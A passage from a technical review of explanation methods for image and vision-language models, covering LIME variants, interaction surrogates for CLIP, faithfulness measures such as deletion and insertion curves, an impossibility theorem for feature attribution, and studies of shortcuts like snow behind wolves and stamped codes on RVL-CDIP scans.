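| Add image patches (higher is better) | 86.48 | 113.35 | 85.18 |
| Remove caption tokens (lower is better) | 4.05 | 4.32 | 7.52 |
| Add caption tokens (higher is better) | 9.89 | 9.26 | 7.47 |

Interaction LIME was slightly better than the gradient method at ranking tokens but hardly better than chance at ranking patches. On OpenAI's original CLIP, the two methods were about equal at ranking tokens, and Interaction LIME was again hardly better than chance at ranking patches. On that model, the patch that Interaction LIME linked most strongly to an object's name lay inside the object's bounding box for 34.9% of COCO examples, compared with 79.0% for the gradient method.

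Moeller and colleagues speculate that the surrogate had too few samples for the image. With 1,000 samples, there are about 100 per token but only five per patch, assuming roughly 200 patches. (They attribute that patch count to ViT-B/32, which has only 49.) That is also only about half a sample per weight, too few to determine the weights uniquely. The explanation is plausible and could be tested by using many more samples. Another possible cause is that CLIP can still recognize most pictures with 30% of the patches missing, so each patch's effect is small and hard to measure. Moeller and colleagues also found Interaction LIME very sensitive to its settings, and a version tuned by its inventors might do better.

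### Surrogates with more terms and more samples

A bilinear surrogate has no terms for the effect of a patch on its own or for two patches that matter together. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, add both in a method called FIxLIP. Its surrogate is

ν(M) ≈ e₀ + Σ eᵢ + Σ eᵢⱼ

where *M* is the set of visible patches and tokens, ν(M) is CLIP's similarity score for them, and the sums run over all visible items and all visible pairs. With 196 patches and 30 tokens, there are 25,425 pairs. FIxLIP can reduce this number by keeping only the pairs between patches and tokens, or only those among the items with the largest individual effects. The 72 top items, for example, have 2,556 pairs.

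FIxLIP gets more scores from each sample because CLIP encodes images and captions separately. Comparing each of 1,000 masked images with each of 1,000 masked captions gives a million scores. Baniecki and colleagues used about two million scores per explanation. These contain less information than two million independent samples would, since each masked image appears in many of them. The user chooses the probability that a patch or token stays visible, and a high probability keeps the samples closer to the original input.

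To test whether explanations could separate several matches, Baniecki and colleagues combined four ImageNet photographs into one picture and named up to four of the objects in the text. They measured the share of the explanation that linked each word to the right photograph, which would be 0.25 by chance. When the text named four objects, methods that assign one number to each image patch or text token scored between 0.28 and 0.37, and FIxLIP scored between 0.81 and 0.86. XCLIP, a gradient method from Moeller and colleagues that covers only patch-token pairs, scored 0.92.

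The low scores confirm the argument about the dog and the cat, since a single number per patch cannot depend on the word. But the test assumes that CLIP matches each word with the right photograph, and a faithful explanation would score lower if CLIP matched a word with the wrong one. The ranking also changed with the test. When Baniecki and colleagues removed and added patches and tokens, FIxLIP did better than XCLIP, which they attribute to the terms that XCLIP leaves out.

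A linear surrogate with 72 items has more than 2,600 coefficients. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of samples by replacing the linear surrogate with an ensemble of decision trees and calculating the interactions exactly from the trees. Two items can interact in a tree only if they are on the same path from its root to a leaf, so most pairs get a value of zero.

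Thies and colleagues compared the methods on 200 COCO images with captions, using between 1,000 and 100,000 calls to CLIP per explanation. The trees gave better insertion and deletion results than FIxLIP's regression with the same number of calls. They can also estimate the interactions that the trees miss and add them to the result, but for CLIP this correction took about ten times as long and did not help.

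### Removing concepts from the embeddings

A weight between two regions shows where two images match, but not whether the match depends on colour, texture or shape. In *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026) look for these properties with a sparse autoencoder. They remove one of the autoencoder's features from the first image's embedding and measure how much the similarity falls, then do the same for the second image. The feature's importance is the sum of the two changes.

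Removing features from an embedding avoids replacement colours, but the altered embedding still has to resemble a real one. Roberts and colleagues tested this on collages of four small pictures, comparing the removal of a feature with six ways of covering one picture, including black, grey and heavy blur. They measured how unusual the altered embeddings were. With the image encoder DINOv2, removing a feature averaged 0.65, while covering a picture averaged between 1.06 and 1.71, depending on the method. Removing features also produced less unusual embeddings with the other five encoders. On fashion photographs, it did so only when the autoencoder had at least about 200 features.

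An unchanged embedding would do even better on this measure, so the measure cannot show that the method removed the right thing. A second test provides some evidence that it did. When Roberts and colleagues removed a feature for a picture that appeared in both collages, the cosine similarity fell in 91% to 95% of pairs, depending on how many of the other pictures differed.

They also trained a linear regression to predict the similarity of two images from the 1,500 importance values in its explanation. The regression reached an average R² of 0.94, compared with 0.73 for importance values obtained by blurring the image. This is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems. Roberts and colleagues prove that if the similarity is a plain dot product and the autoencoder reconstructs the embeddings exactly, the importance values add up to twice the similarity score. A high R² is therefore expected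 when these conditions nearly hold. The R² would also stay the same if the names of all the features were swapped, because the regression uses only their values.

### Whether the methods reveal a bias

None of these papers reports testing an encoder with a known bias, such as reliance on background or skin tone, to check whether the explanations reveal it. Baniecki et al. and Moeller et al. name discovering biases as a possible use. Several of the examples suggest a bias, but none confirms one.

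In one of Baniecki and colleagues' examples, the strongest interaction linked the caption token "doll" to an image patch showing the word "dollar". They comment that CLIP may be right for the wrong reasons. If so, it matched the caption to printed letters instead of an object, which a map with one number per patch could not have shown. Covering only the printed word and rescoring the image would test this directly.

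For each of three CLIP models, Moeller and colleagues examined about 200 COCO examples in which less than a fifth of the positive attribution for an object's name fell inside the object's bounding box. About half showed scenes whose objects usually appear together, such as bathrooms and baseball fields. CLIP may rely on the rest of the scene to recognize an object, but the explanation could also be misleading, because the method assigns values to patches at a late layer, where each patch's vector already contains information from other patches.

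Stronger evidence that CLIP responds to the objects themselves comes from replacing one object in a caption with a plausible but wrong one. The similarity fell in 95.2% of 100 hand-checked COCO examples, and so did the value linking the word to the object's location. The explanation therefore usually follows a change in the caption. A test for reliance on background would have to change the scene and keep the object.

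In a fashion example from Roberts and colleagues, one of the five most important features for the similarity of two striped tops seemed to represent the contrast between a garment and its background. Roberts and colleagues suggest removing the feature or choosing fine-tuning data that reduces its influence. They do not show that it caused wrong search results. The feature's name comes from looking at the image patches that activate it most.

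Skin tone is harder to detect with methods that hide regions, for the same reason that the sepia tint in Ribeiro and colleagues' example is hard to detect. Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues found that the early layers of their networks responded most to the skin of the forehead and cheeks, while the final embedding depended more on the nose and the area between the eyes. Their maps do not show whether the network used the skin's colour, its texture or the lighting. A sparse autoencoder could have a separate feature for skin tone, but Roberts and colleagues tested their method on clothing and collages, not on faces.

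## How faithfulness is measured, and what each measure misses

Researchers rarely know what an image model relies on, so they usually have no correct answer to compare an explanation with. Instead, they measure something related to faithfulness, such as how well the surrogate fits the model's outputs or how fast the model's score drops when they hide the highest-ranked regions. An unfaithful explanation can do well on these measures, and a faithful one can do badly on some of them.

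### Surrogate R²

R² compares the surrogate's errors with the variation in the model's scores:

R² = 1 − Σ πₓ(z)(f(z) − g(z′))² / Σ πₓ(z)(f(z) − f̄)²

Here f̄ is the weighted average score, and the other symbols mean the same as in LIME's loss. If the variance of the scores is 0.04 and the surrogate's squared errors average 0.01, R² is 0.75. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested estimating faithfulness on the perturbed samples and showing the result to users. They thought this estimate could also help in choosing between types of surrogate, such as linear models and decision trees.

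A low R² is a useful warning, but it does not identify the cause. Knab and colleagues note in their survey that the surrogate may be too simple, the features inadequate or the perturbed samples uninformative. A high R² guarantees a good fit only on the perturbed samples, so the duck's surrogate could reach an R² of 1 with a coefficient of zero for the water.

R² also rises with the number of coefficients. If researchers compute it on the same samples they used to fit the regression, 150 coefficients give an R² of about 0.13 on pure noise with 1,200 samples, and 0.5 with 300. Fresh samples remove this inflation, but the result still depends on how LIME alters the image.

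### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (2018) introduced the deletion and insertion tests, and Lu and colleagues used a version of them on face verification maps. For a classifier, deletion hides pixels in order of importance, starting with the most important, and plots the class probability against the share of the image hidden. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. The score for each test is the area under its curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

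Like LIME, the tests need replacement values. In the duck example, the blue water adds 0.6 to the score and the barred wing adds 0.2. The table shows the deletion results for two rankings, assuming that the two regions are the same size and nothing else in the picture affects the score.

| Replacement value in the test | Ranking | Scores during deletion | Area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
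| Region's average colour | Wing first | 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Region's average colour | Water first | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.85 |
| Flat grey | Wing first | 0.9, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.60 |
| Flat grey | Water first | 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.40 |

With average colours, the ranking that puts the wing first scores better. LIME also produces this ranking when it uses average colours, so a researcher who uses them for both LIME and the test would reward LIME for its error. In both cases, the ranking that does better on deletion also does better on insertion.

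*Believe The HiPe* (2021) reports that its maps, which are made by altering the input, beat all the others on insertion. It describes this result as expected because the maps and the test alter images in comparable ways. A comparison with gradient methods therefore partly measures how closely each method resembles the test, though this does not make the maps wrong.

The tests can also mislead when the model reacts to the replacement itself. *EvalAttAI* (2023) warns that models never learn to interpret missing or replaced pixels, which may introduce errors. This problem can be serious enough that random explanations do about as well as real ones, as Jain and colleagues found for ResNet-50. *Iterative and Adaptive Sampling with Spatial Attention for Black-Box Model Explanations* (2019) uses flat grey for deletion but starts insertion from a blurred picture, because the model would respond to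 the shapes of the pixels on an empty canvas. However, blur can leave some of the evidence visible.

Deletion and insertion can rank methods differently. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because it starts from the real image and at first stays close to it, while insertion starts from a black image, far from the real one. The paper also finds that sharp maps do better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion.

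In the ImageNet results of *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), the deletion and insertion tests rank ε-LRP and RISE in opposite orders. ε-LRP, which traces a prediction backwards through the network, had a much better deletion score than RISE (0.014 against 0.044) but a much worse insertion score (0.28 against 0.50). LIME scored 0.051 on deletion and 0.34 on insertion. On MNIST's handwritten digits, LIME was clearly worse than the other two methods on both tests. This may be partly because LIME gives every pixel in a superpixel the same value, so each test hides or reveals those pixels in an arbitrary order.

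These curves have an advantage over separate coefficients when evidence is redundant, because they hide more and more regions together. In the wolf example, suppose the fur and the six snow regions are the same size. Hiding the fur first gives a deletion area of 0.84, while hiding the snow first gives 0.80. The right ranking gets the better, lower area, but only slightly, even though snow accounts for 90% of the score. The test also doesn't use the size of the coefficients, so it can't penalize a map that ranks the regions correctly but exaggerates one of them.

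Shah and Sheppard used a simpler version of insertion in *Evaluating Explanations of Convolutional Neural Network Image Classifications*. They kept between one and 25 of LIME's highest-weighted superpixels, hid the rest, and checked whether the network still recognized the class. Their cats-and-dogs network made no errors on the full test images. With only one superpixel visible, it still recognized 85% of the cats, but it needed 25 superpixels, or about half the image, to recognize 90% of the dogs.

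Shah and Sheppard suggest that dogs need more complex explanations because they vary more in appearance. Another possibility is that the network tends to predict "cat" when it has little evidence, in which case almost any superpixel from a cat image would be enough to produce the correct label. Their flower network similarly overpredicted one class, labelling 284 test images as daisies when only 146 were. Repeating the test with random superpixels would show how much LIME's selection contributes.

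Another proposed measure is to train a new network on the explanations alone and check whether it learns the classes. But the new network could learn from anything in the visible pixels, including features that the original network ignores.

### Recall on models with known features

Ribeiro and colleagues avoided some of these problems in their recall test on product reviews because they knew which words their classifiers used. LIME's recall was above 90% for both sparse logistic regression and decision trees, on both book and DVD reviews, with 15,000 perturbed samples and ten listed words per explanation. A simpler method that removed one word at a time did badly on the decision trees, because removing one word often leaves a tree's output the same.

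Recall does not count false alarms. If the classifier uses only four words, a list of those four and six irrelevant ones still has a recall of 100%. Recall also ignores the sign and size of the coefficients.

In a second experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues did use the coefficients. They marked a random quarter of the features as untrustworthy, then tested how well explanations predicted whether removing those features would change the classifier's output. LIME did better than the alternatives on all four classifiers, including a random forest that used averaged word embeddings. This is good evidence that a surrogate can be useful for an embedding-based model, at least when the inputs are words.

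The results are weaker evidence about images, where LIME has to fill hidden superpixels with replacement values. The classifiers in the recall test used words, the same features as the explanation. An image network does not take superpixels as input, so there is no list of the superpixels it uses. Recall can be low even for a simple classifier. LIME recovered only 52% of the important features in Gaudel and colleagues' test on the tabular Compas data. To get a known answer for images, researchers can plant a shortcut in the training data.

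### Agreement across runs and with people

Agreement across runs measures stability, not faithfulness. A method that always highlighted the centre of the image would score perfectly without using the model.

Low agreement is also ambiguous. Knab and colleagues define instability to include variation caused by sampling, small changes to the input and changes to the model, and they point out that a user may not know which is responsible. Variation from sampling is an error, but an explanation should change if the model has changed in a relevant way.

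Agreement with human judgment measures plausibility. A common version, intersection over union, takes the highlighted area and a box that people have drawn around the object, and divides the area they share by the total area they cover. Suppose the box around the duck covers 20% of the picture, and the wing inside it covers 5% of the picture. A map that highlights only the wing scores 0.25, while a map that highlights only the water outside the box scores zero. The classifier depends mostly on the water, so the measure gives the more faithful map the lower score.

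*RISE* argues that regions marked by people cannot test whether an explanation identifies the true cause of a decision. *Poly-CAM* (2022) instead calls visual assessment the gold standard, because deletion and insertion tests produce unnatural images. That criticism of the tests is sound, but it does not make visual assessment a gold standard. A person who compares a map with a photograph can judge whether the map looks sensible, but has no independent evidence of what the model used.

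### Networks that predict well but produce different maps

Re Depaolini and Hasson measured agreement between the explanations of different networks. They used 1,367 AI-generated images that 25 people had rated for authenticity, after excluding images whose prompts asked for unrealistic content such as illustrations. For each of the six frozen encoders, they trained ten heads to predict the average human rating, each with a different random seed and division of the data.

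Their version of LIME divided each image into at most 150 SLIC superpixels and drew 1,200 perturbed samples per image. It kept each superpixel with a probability of 0.7 and replaced the others with the image's average colour. With 150 superpixels, a typical sample hides about 45, compared with 75 at a keep probability of 0.5. The regression gave more weight to samples with more visible superpixels.

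Re Depaolini and Hasson also calculated a weighted R² for every image to check that the surrogate approximated the network. The values ranged from 0.21 to 0.82, so some maps came from surrogates that accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. The table gives the averages for each encoder.

| Encoder | Correlation with human ratings | Surrogate R² | Correlation of LIME maps across heads |
|---|---|---|---|
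| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.86 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.76 |

Because the people who rated the images did not fully agree, even an ideal model could reach a correlation of only about 0.82 with their average ratings.

The maps from different heads on the same encoder were similar overall but agreed less on the most important areas. For the top 5% of each map, the intersection over union averaged between 0.39 and 0.52, so two maps shared roughly 56% to 68% of that area. These figures do not separate LIME's sampling error from real differences between the heads. They also do not show how stable the explanations would be with a different encoder, because all ten heads shared one.

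To compare encoders, Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged each encoder's ten maps and correlated the averages. LIME's correlations were low overall and highest between the two VGG networks. Maps made by masking small patches had correlations near zero, except between the two VGG networks (0.35). Grad-CAM, which uses gradients from inside the network, gave moderate agreement. The maps differed even between encoders that predicted the ratings about equally well, although not all six encoders performed equally.

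The low agreement between the LIME maps probably reflects systematic differences between encoders rather than sampling error. If single maps from one encoder correlate at 0.76 and their errors are independent, two averages of ten such maps each should correlate at about 0.97.

Re Depaolini and Hasson conclude that the explanations are non-identifiable from the models' behaviour, meaning that the available evidence fits several different explanations equally well. Here, the evidence is how well a network predicts the ratings, and the unknown is which parts of an image affect people's judgments. Suppose distorted hands and wrong shadows usually appear in the same images. One network could rely on the hands and another on the shadows, and both could predict the ratings well. Each map could be faithful to its own network, but the ratings alone would not show whether the hands or the shadows affected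 people's judgments.

The networks seemed to use different information. People's ratings of authenticity and image quality correlated at 0.84, so a network could predict authenticity well by judging quality. After Re Depaolini and Hasson controlled for quality, the VGG networks' predictions had almost no correlation with authenticity (0.01 and 0.03), while the other four networks' correlations were between 0.15 and 0.24. Yet the VGG networks had the highest surrogate R² and agreed most with each other, and neither result made their maps a better guide to what people consider authentic.

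To test faithfulness, researchers have to compare a map with the behaviour of the network it explains, as Jain and colleagues did in their removal test. Disagreement between two networks is not evidence that either network's explanation is unfaithful.

The LIME maps may still be unfaithful. Patches of average colour may affect each encoder differently. The resulting error would appear in all ten of an encoder's maps because the heads share the encoder, so averaging the maps would not remove it. Re Depaolini and Hasson acknowledge that they did not run formal sanity checks on the explanation methods within each network.

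### The impossibility theorem

An explanation that is correct by its own definition may not answer the user's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) considers a user who wants to know how a model's output would change if a feature changed a little. For example, the user may ask whether a disease score responds to the brightness of a watermark on an X-ray.

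The user has to decide, from the explanation alone, whether the model ignores the feature or responds to it. Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer among all models that ignore the feature, and sensitivity is the lowest probability among all models that respond to it. Someone who flips a coin gets 0.5 for both. The theorem states that, for certain explanation methods and any rule for reading their output,

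specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Guessing already achieves a sum of 1, so no rule can do better in the worst case. The same holds for deciding whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the score.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the values it assigns to features add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for a baseline, such as a black image or the training data. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of one function per feature, the value assigned to each feature depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

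There are also two assumptions about the setting. The baseline must include values outside the small range of changes the user asks about, and the set of possible models must include models that behave in any of the ways under consideration within that range and follow straight lines outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

A small example shows why the theorem holds. Suppose the watermark has a brightness of 1 in the image and 0 in the baseline. Two models each give a score of 0.5 at brightness 1 and 0.2 at brightness 0. Between 0.9 and 1.1, the first model's score rises from 0.4 to 0.6, while the second's falls from 0.6 to 0.4. If nothing else affects the score, completeness requires a value of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 for the watermark in both models. The user cannot tell from this number whether a slightly brighter watermark would raise or lower the score.

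Bilodeau and colleagues' result does not cover LIME, which they list among the methods that are not complete and linear. In the wolf example, LIME's coefficients add up to 0.27, although hiding everything lowers the score by 1.0. The watermark example still applies to LIME on images. If the watermark is one region and LIME replaces it with the baseline, LIME tests it only at brightness 1 and 0. The two models give the same scores at those levels, so LIME explains both models identically, whatever kernel or penalty it uses. Smoothed LIME could distinguish the models because it darkens regions only slightly.

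Bilodeau and colleagues also tested a version of LIME that added random noise to individual pixels, instead of hiding superpixels as the usual image version does. It drew only 100 samples, too few to determine the coefficients for a 784-pixel MNIST image without a regularization penalty. LIME did no better than chance on the three image datasets. Exact gradients also failed there, so the small sample cannot be the whole explanation. On some tabular tasks, LIME and gradients did much better than chance, while SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost all the experiments.

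The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show that explanations of typical trained networks are uninformative. The experiments with SHAP and integrated gradients are evidence that the problem also occurs in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average result for a very simple family of one-feature models. For a suitable baseline, the sign of a complete and linear explanation disagrees with the direction of the model's response in at least a quarter of cases.

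*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as an unsurprising statement that linear models cannot capture highly nonlinear ones, and presents an impossibility result for simpler functions. This seems to understate the theorem, because a function of one feature with a few straight segments is enough for a counterexample. Bilodeau and colleagues also propose testing the user's question directly on the model as a way forward, though *Sum-of-Parts* objects that they offer no clear one.

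To find out whether a model responds to a feature, the user makes random changes to it within the range of interest and checks whether any of them moves the score far enough. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that with *n* changes this test can achieve

specificity = 1 and sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

Here δ is the range of the changes, ε is the smallest effect that matters, and *L* is a limit on how fast the score can change with the feature. For a range of 0.05, an effect of 0.01 and *L* = 1, five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary separately. In Bilodeau and colleagues' example, a ten-pixel watermark requires about 20,000 queries for a sensitivity above 90%.

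A user who already suspects the watermark can change the brightness of the whole watermark at once, which makes it a single feature again. This takes much less work, but it cannot reveal a shortcut the user has not thought to vary.

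## Two shortcuts examined with LIME: snow behind wolves and codes on scanned documents

Nobody can test a model directly for a shortcut they have not thought of, so an explanation that points to one would be especially useful. Two studies suggest that LIME can point to shortcuts in image classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) trained a classifier to rely on snow, then asked students what it was using. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, used LIME to look for identification codes that classifiers exploit on scanned pages. In both studies the researchers already knew about the shortcut, which helped them check the explanations but makes the results weaker evidence about shortcuts that nobody suspects.

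### The husky and wolf experiment

Ribeiro and colleagues chose 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. They ran the photographs through Inception, an image network that Google had already trained, and used the output of its first max-pooling layer as the embedding. This layer comes early in the network, so its values describe simple features, such as edges and patches of colour, and their positions in the picture. They trained a logistic regression on these values to separate wolves from huskies.

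The logistic regression learned to rely on snow from the 20 training photographs. Inception only supplied the features, though later papers often describe the result as a bias of Inception. The Inception layer outputs well over 100,000 values per photograph, so a linear classifier could separate 20 photographs in many ways, and nothing in the training data favoured using the animal over using the snow. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

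The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions but no explanations. Eight predictions were correct. In the other two, the classifier labeled a husky on snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished the animals. They then saw the same ten photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow, the background or something equivalent.

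| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Assuming no student who had named the snow later dropped it, 13 of the 15 who had missed it named it the second time. Ribeiro and colleagues add that the students were much more certain about it, and acknowledge that the sample was small.

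### What the students' answers cannot show

The snow was an easy shortcut to find because it was plainly visible and decided every prediction. Students could have identified it from the ten photographs even without explanations, since snow matched the prediction in all ten and the animal in only eight. This probably explains why nearly half of them had already mentioned snow, although all of them had other guesses too. A shortcut that is faint, or that affects only some predictions, would give users much less evidence.

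The experiment also had no control group. The students looked at the same pictures twice, so some might have noticed the snow the second time without the explanations. They might also have taken the repeated question as a sign that their first answer was incomplete. One control group could have seen the photographs again without explanations, and another with randomly chosen regions highlighted.

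In a text experiment in the same paper, Ribeiro and colleagues asked 100 people per condition to choose which of two classifiers would work better on new data. People did best with LIME, but they also did well with a simpler method that removes words until the prediction changes. The wolf experiment had no similar comparison, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from LIME in particular.

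Every student judged a classifier that relied on snow, so the experiment could not measure false alarms. If LIME had also highlighted snow for a sound classifier, because grey patches on a white background lowered its score, students might well have accused that classifier of the same bias. An explanation is useful for finding bias only if people can use it to tell a biased classifier from a sound one.

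The answers also do not establish which property of the background the classifier used. The evaluators accepted both "snow" and "background". The classifier responded to light backgrounds as well as to snow, so the cue may have been brightness in the lower part of the picture. This would matter when fixing the classifier, because adding photographs of huskies on snow to the training data might not prevent mistakes on huskies photographed on pale sand.

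### A reproduction with raw pixels

A student at Utrecht University later reproduced the experiment for a bachelor's thesis, van Busschbach's *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME* (2023). The thesis used 30 photographs from Google Images, 20 for training and ten for testing, each reduced to 128 × 128 pixels. All the wolves had snow in the lower half of the picture and none of the huskies did. The main change was that the logistic regression received the raw colour values of the pixels, 49,152 numbers per photograph, instead of an embedding. The result therefore says little about LIME on embedding-based classifiers. (The thesis describes the original features as coming from a softmax layer, but Ribeiro and colleagues used a max-pooling layer.)

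This classifier was less clearly biased than the original. It labelled seven of the ten test photographs correctly, and random guessing would do at least that well 17% of the time. Because the test photographs had the same bias as the training photographs, a classifier that relied only on snow should have labelled nearly all of them correctly. This one probably used snow along with other colour patterns that happened to separate the 20 training photographs.

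Van Busschbach explained the classifier's predictions for three photographs: a wolf on snow, a husky without snow, and a husky on snow that the classifier labelled a wolf. The program divided each photograph into regions with SLIC, scored 5,000 copies with some regions painted grey, and coloured the six regions with the highest positive coefficients.

Snow was prominent in two of the three explanations. For the wolf, most of the coloured regions were snow in the lower half, but one was the animal's brown leg. For the husky on snow, the regions included snow at the bottom and a white area in the upper left. Van Busschbach points out that most of the training wolves had a brown leg in about the same place, and that some had snow all around them. These accounts are plausible, but van Busschbach formed them after seeing the maps. Covering the leg in several photographs would have tested the first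 account directly.

For the husky without snow, every coefficient was zero. The surrogate was fitted to the classifier's labels, and all 5,000 copies were labelled "husky", so a constant matched them perfectly. Ribeiro and colleagues allow the output being explained to be either a probability or a yes-or-no label. If hiding a region had lowered the probability of "husky" from 0.95 to 0.85, the label would have stayed the same, but a surrogate fitted to the probabilities could have given that region a nonzero coefficient.

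The zeros also point to a problem that using probabilities would not solve. The classifier may call an animal a husky because the picture has no snow, but LIME can only hide regions, and covering a region with grey does not add snow. A user who examined only husky predictions might therefore never learn that snow mattered.

Van Busschbach could have checked the maps against an exact answer, because this classifier was a logistic regression on pixels. The classifier's raw score, before conversion to a probability, is a weighted sum of pixel values, so Garreau and Mardaoui's formula for linear models gives the exact effect of hiding each region. The formula's inputs are the pixels' weights, original values and replacement values. The thesis does not make this comparison, so its evidence that the maps are right is that they highlight the expected snow.

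The same formula helps explain why different regions ranked highest when van Busschbach replaced hidden regions of the wolf photograph with black instead of grey. Suppose pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, and a region's weights add up to 2. If the region is pure white, hiding it lowers the raw score by 1 with mid-grey and by 2 with black. If it is dark brown with a value of 0.2, hiding it raises the score by 0.6 with mid-grey but lowers it by 0.4 with black.

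The explanations also changed somewhat with the random seed and the number of samples, although the coloured area stayed roughly the same. Some of the variation may come from an unusual choice of weights. According to the thesis, each copy's weight was its distance from the original picture, so the most heavily altered copies counted most, whereas LIME's kernel gives more weight to copies closer to the original.

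Van Busschbach concludes that LIME revealed the bias but is unsuitable for subtler ones. The claim that LIME revealed the bias is reasonable for the two photographs with snow, where someone who already suspects the background would probably find support for that suspicion. The claim about subtler biases goes beyond the evidence, since the thesis did not test one.

### Identification codes on scanned pages

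RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 greyscale scans used to train and compare document classifiers, contains a shortcut that nobody planted. Each scan belongs to one of 16 equally large categories, such as letter, invoice or budget. The pages come from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, and the parties stamped codes on the documents to track them. Larson and Leach (2026) audited the collection in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* and found at least one code on 92.0% of 11,200 sampled pages.

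The codes are strongly correlated with a page's category, even though they don't describe the kind of document it is. Pages with neighbouring numbers tend to belong to the same category, perhaps because companies filed similar documents together and numbered them in order. In the handwritten category, about 99.9% of the codes begin with 5. Larson and Leach trained a classifier on only the position, format and content of the codes, and it correctly categorised 69.2% of the test pages, compared with about 6% for guessing.

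The codes therefore contain enough information to be a shortcut. Larson and Leach tested whether image classifiers use this shortcut by training a detector to find the codes, painting over them in white, and measuring the classifiers' accuracy again.

| Model | Codes present (%) | Codes erased from test pages (%) | Trained and tested without codes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90.9 | 87.7 | 90.2 |
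| DocXClassifier | 94.0 | 93.2 | not tested |
| Donut | 95.2 | 84.2 | not tested |
| SigLIP | 56.2 | 58.1 | not applicable |

The first three models had been trained on RVL-CDIP with the codes in place. SigLIP, which matches images with text, had never been trained on the dataset and serves as a control. Its accuracy and that of three similar models rose slightly when white patches replaced the codes, so the patches did not generally make pages harder to classify. The first three models' drops in accuracy are therefore good evidence that they had learned to use the codes.

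The effect ranges from less than one percentage point for DocXClassifier to 11 for Donut, so evidence about one network does not carry over to another. ResNet-50 lost 3.2 points, but a ResNet-50 trained without codes lost only 0.7, so the rest of the page contains nearly enough information to replace the codes. Accuracy can also understate reliance on the codes, because a prediction may stay correct while its probability falls sharply.

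Classifiers depended on the codes most when a page did not clearly support its label. Larson and Leach found 3,553 test pages whose category was unknown, mixed or uncertain. Erasing the codes lowered the image models' accuracy by 11.6 to 18.3 points on these pages, compared with 2.2 to 3.6 points on the rest. By Larson and Leach's own figures, the doubtful pages make up 9% of the test set and account for about a third of the lost correct predictions, although they say that most of the effect falls on these pages. The models seem to use the codes partly to reproduce labels that a page's content does not justify.

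Earlier studies had similar results. According to Telnoff and colleagues, Saifullah and colleagues found in *The Reality of High Performing Deep Learning Models* (2024) that the codes affected between 25% and 50% of predictions. That study relied on explanation methods, so it cannot independently confirm what such methods reveal. It also found that standard LIME failed to expose the codes. *Spurious Cues in RVL-CDIP and Tobacco3482 Document Classification* (Larson, Duwal and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence. Telnoff and colleagues report that, in that study, leading models lost substantial accuracy when the codes were covered.

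### Superpixels and text boxes compared

Telnoff and colleagues asked whether LIME had missed the codes because superpixels suit photographs better than pages of text. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, replaced its final layer, and trained it on all 320,000 training pages. They kept the version from the third of ten passes through the data because the network overfitted after that. They explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which look alike and were often confused by the network.

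Their version of LIME hid each region with probability 1/2 by painting it black, then fitted a linear surrogate without a penalty. They varied the number of samples from 100 to 8,000. Under their kernel formula, a copy of a 100-region page with 40 regions hidden gets about four times the weight of a copy with 60 hidden.

As an alternative to superpixels, they used optical character recognition (OCR) software, which finds pieces of text and draws a rectangle around each one. In the simplest version, these text boxes are LIME's only features and the background gets no coefficient. Other versions divide the background into a grid. The table shows the main results. Stability is the average rank correlation between explanations from repeated runs, where 1 means every run ranked the regions in the same order.

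| Regions | Stability | R² | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| Text boxes and one background region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes and a 10 × 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 |
| Text boxes and a 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |
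| 4 × 4 grid only | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |

(These figures follow the paper's results table. Its text gives a deletion score of 0.389 for the 4 × 4 grid and swaps the scores of Quickshift and SLIC.)

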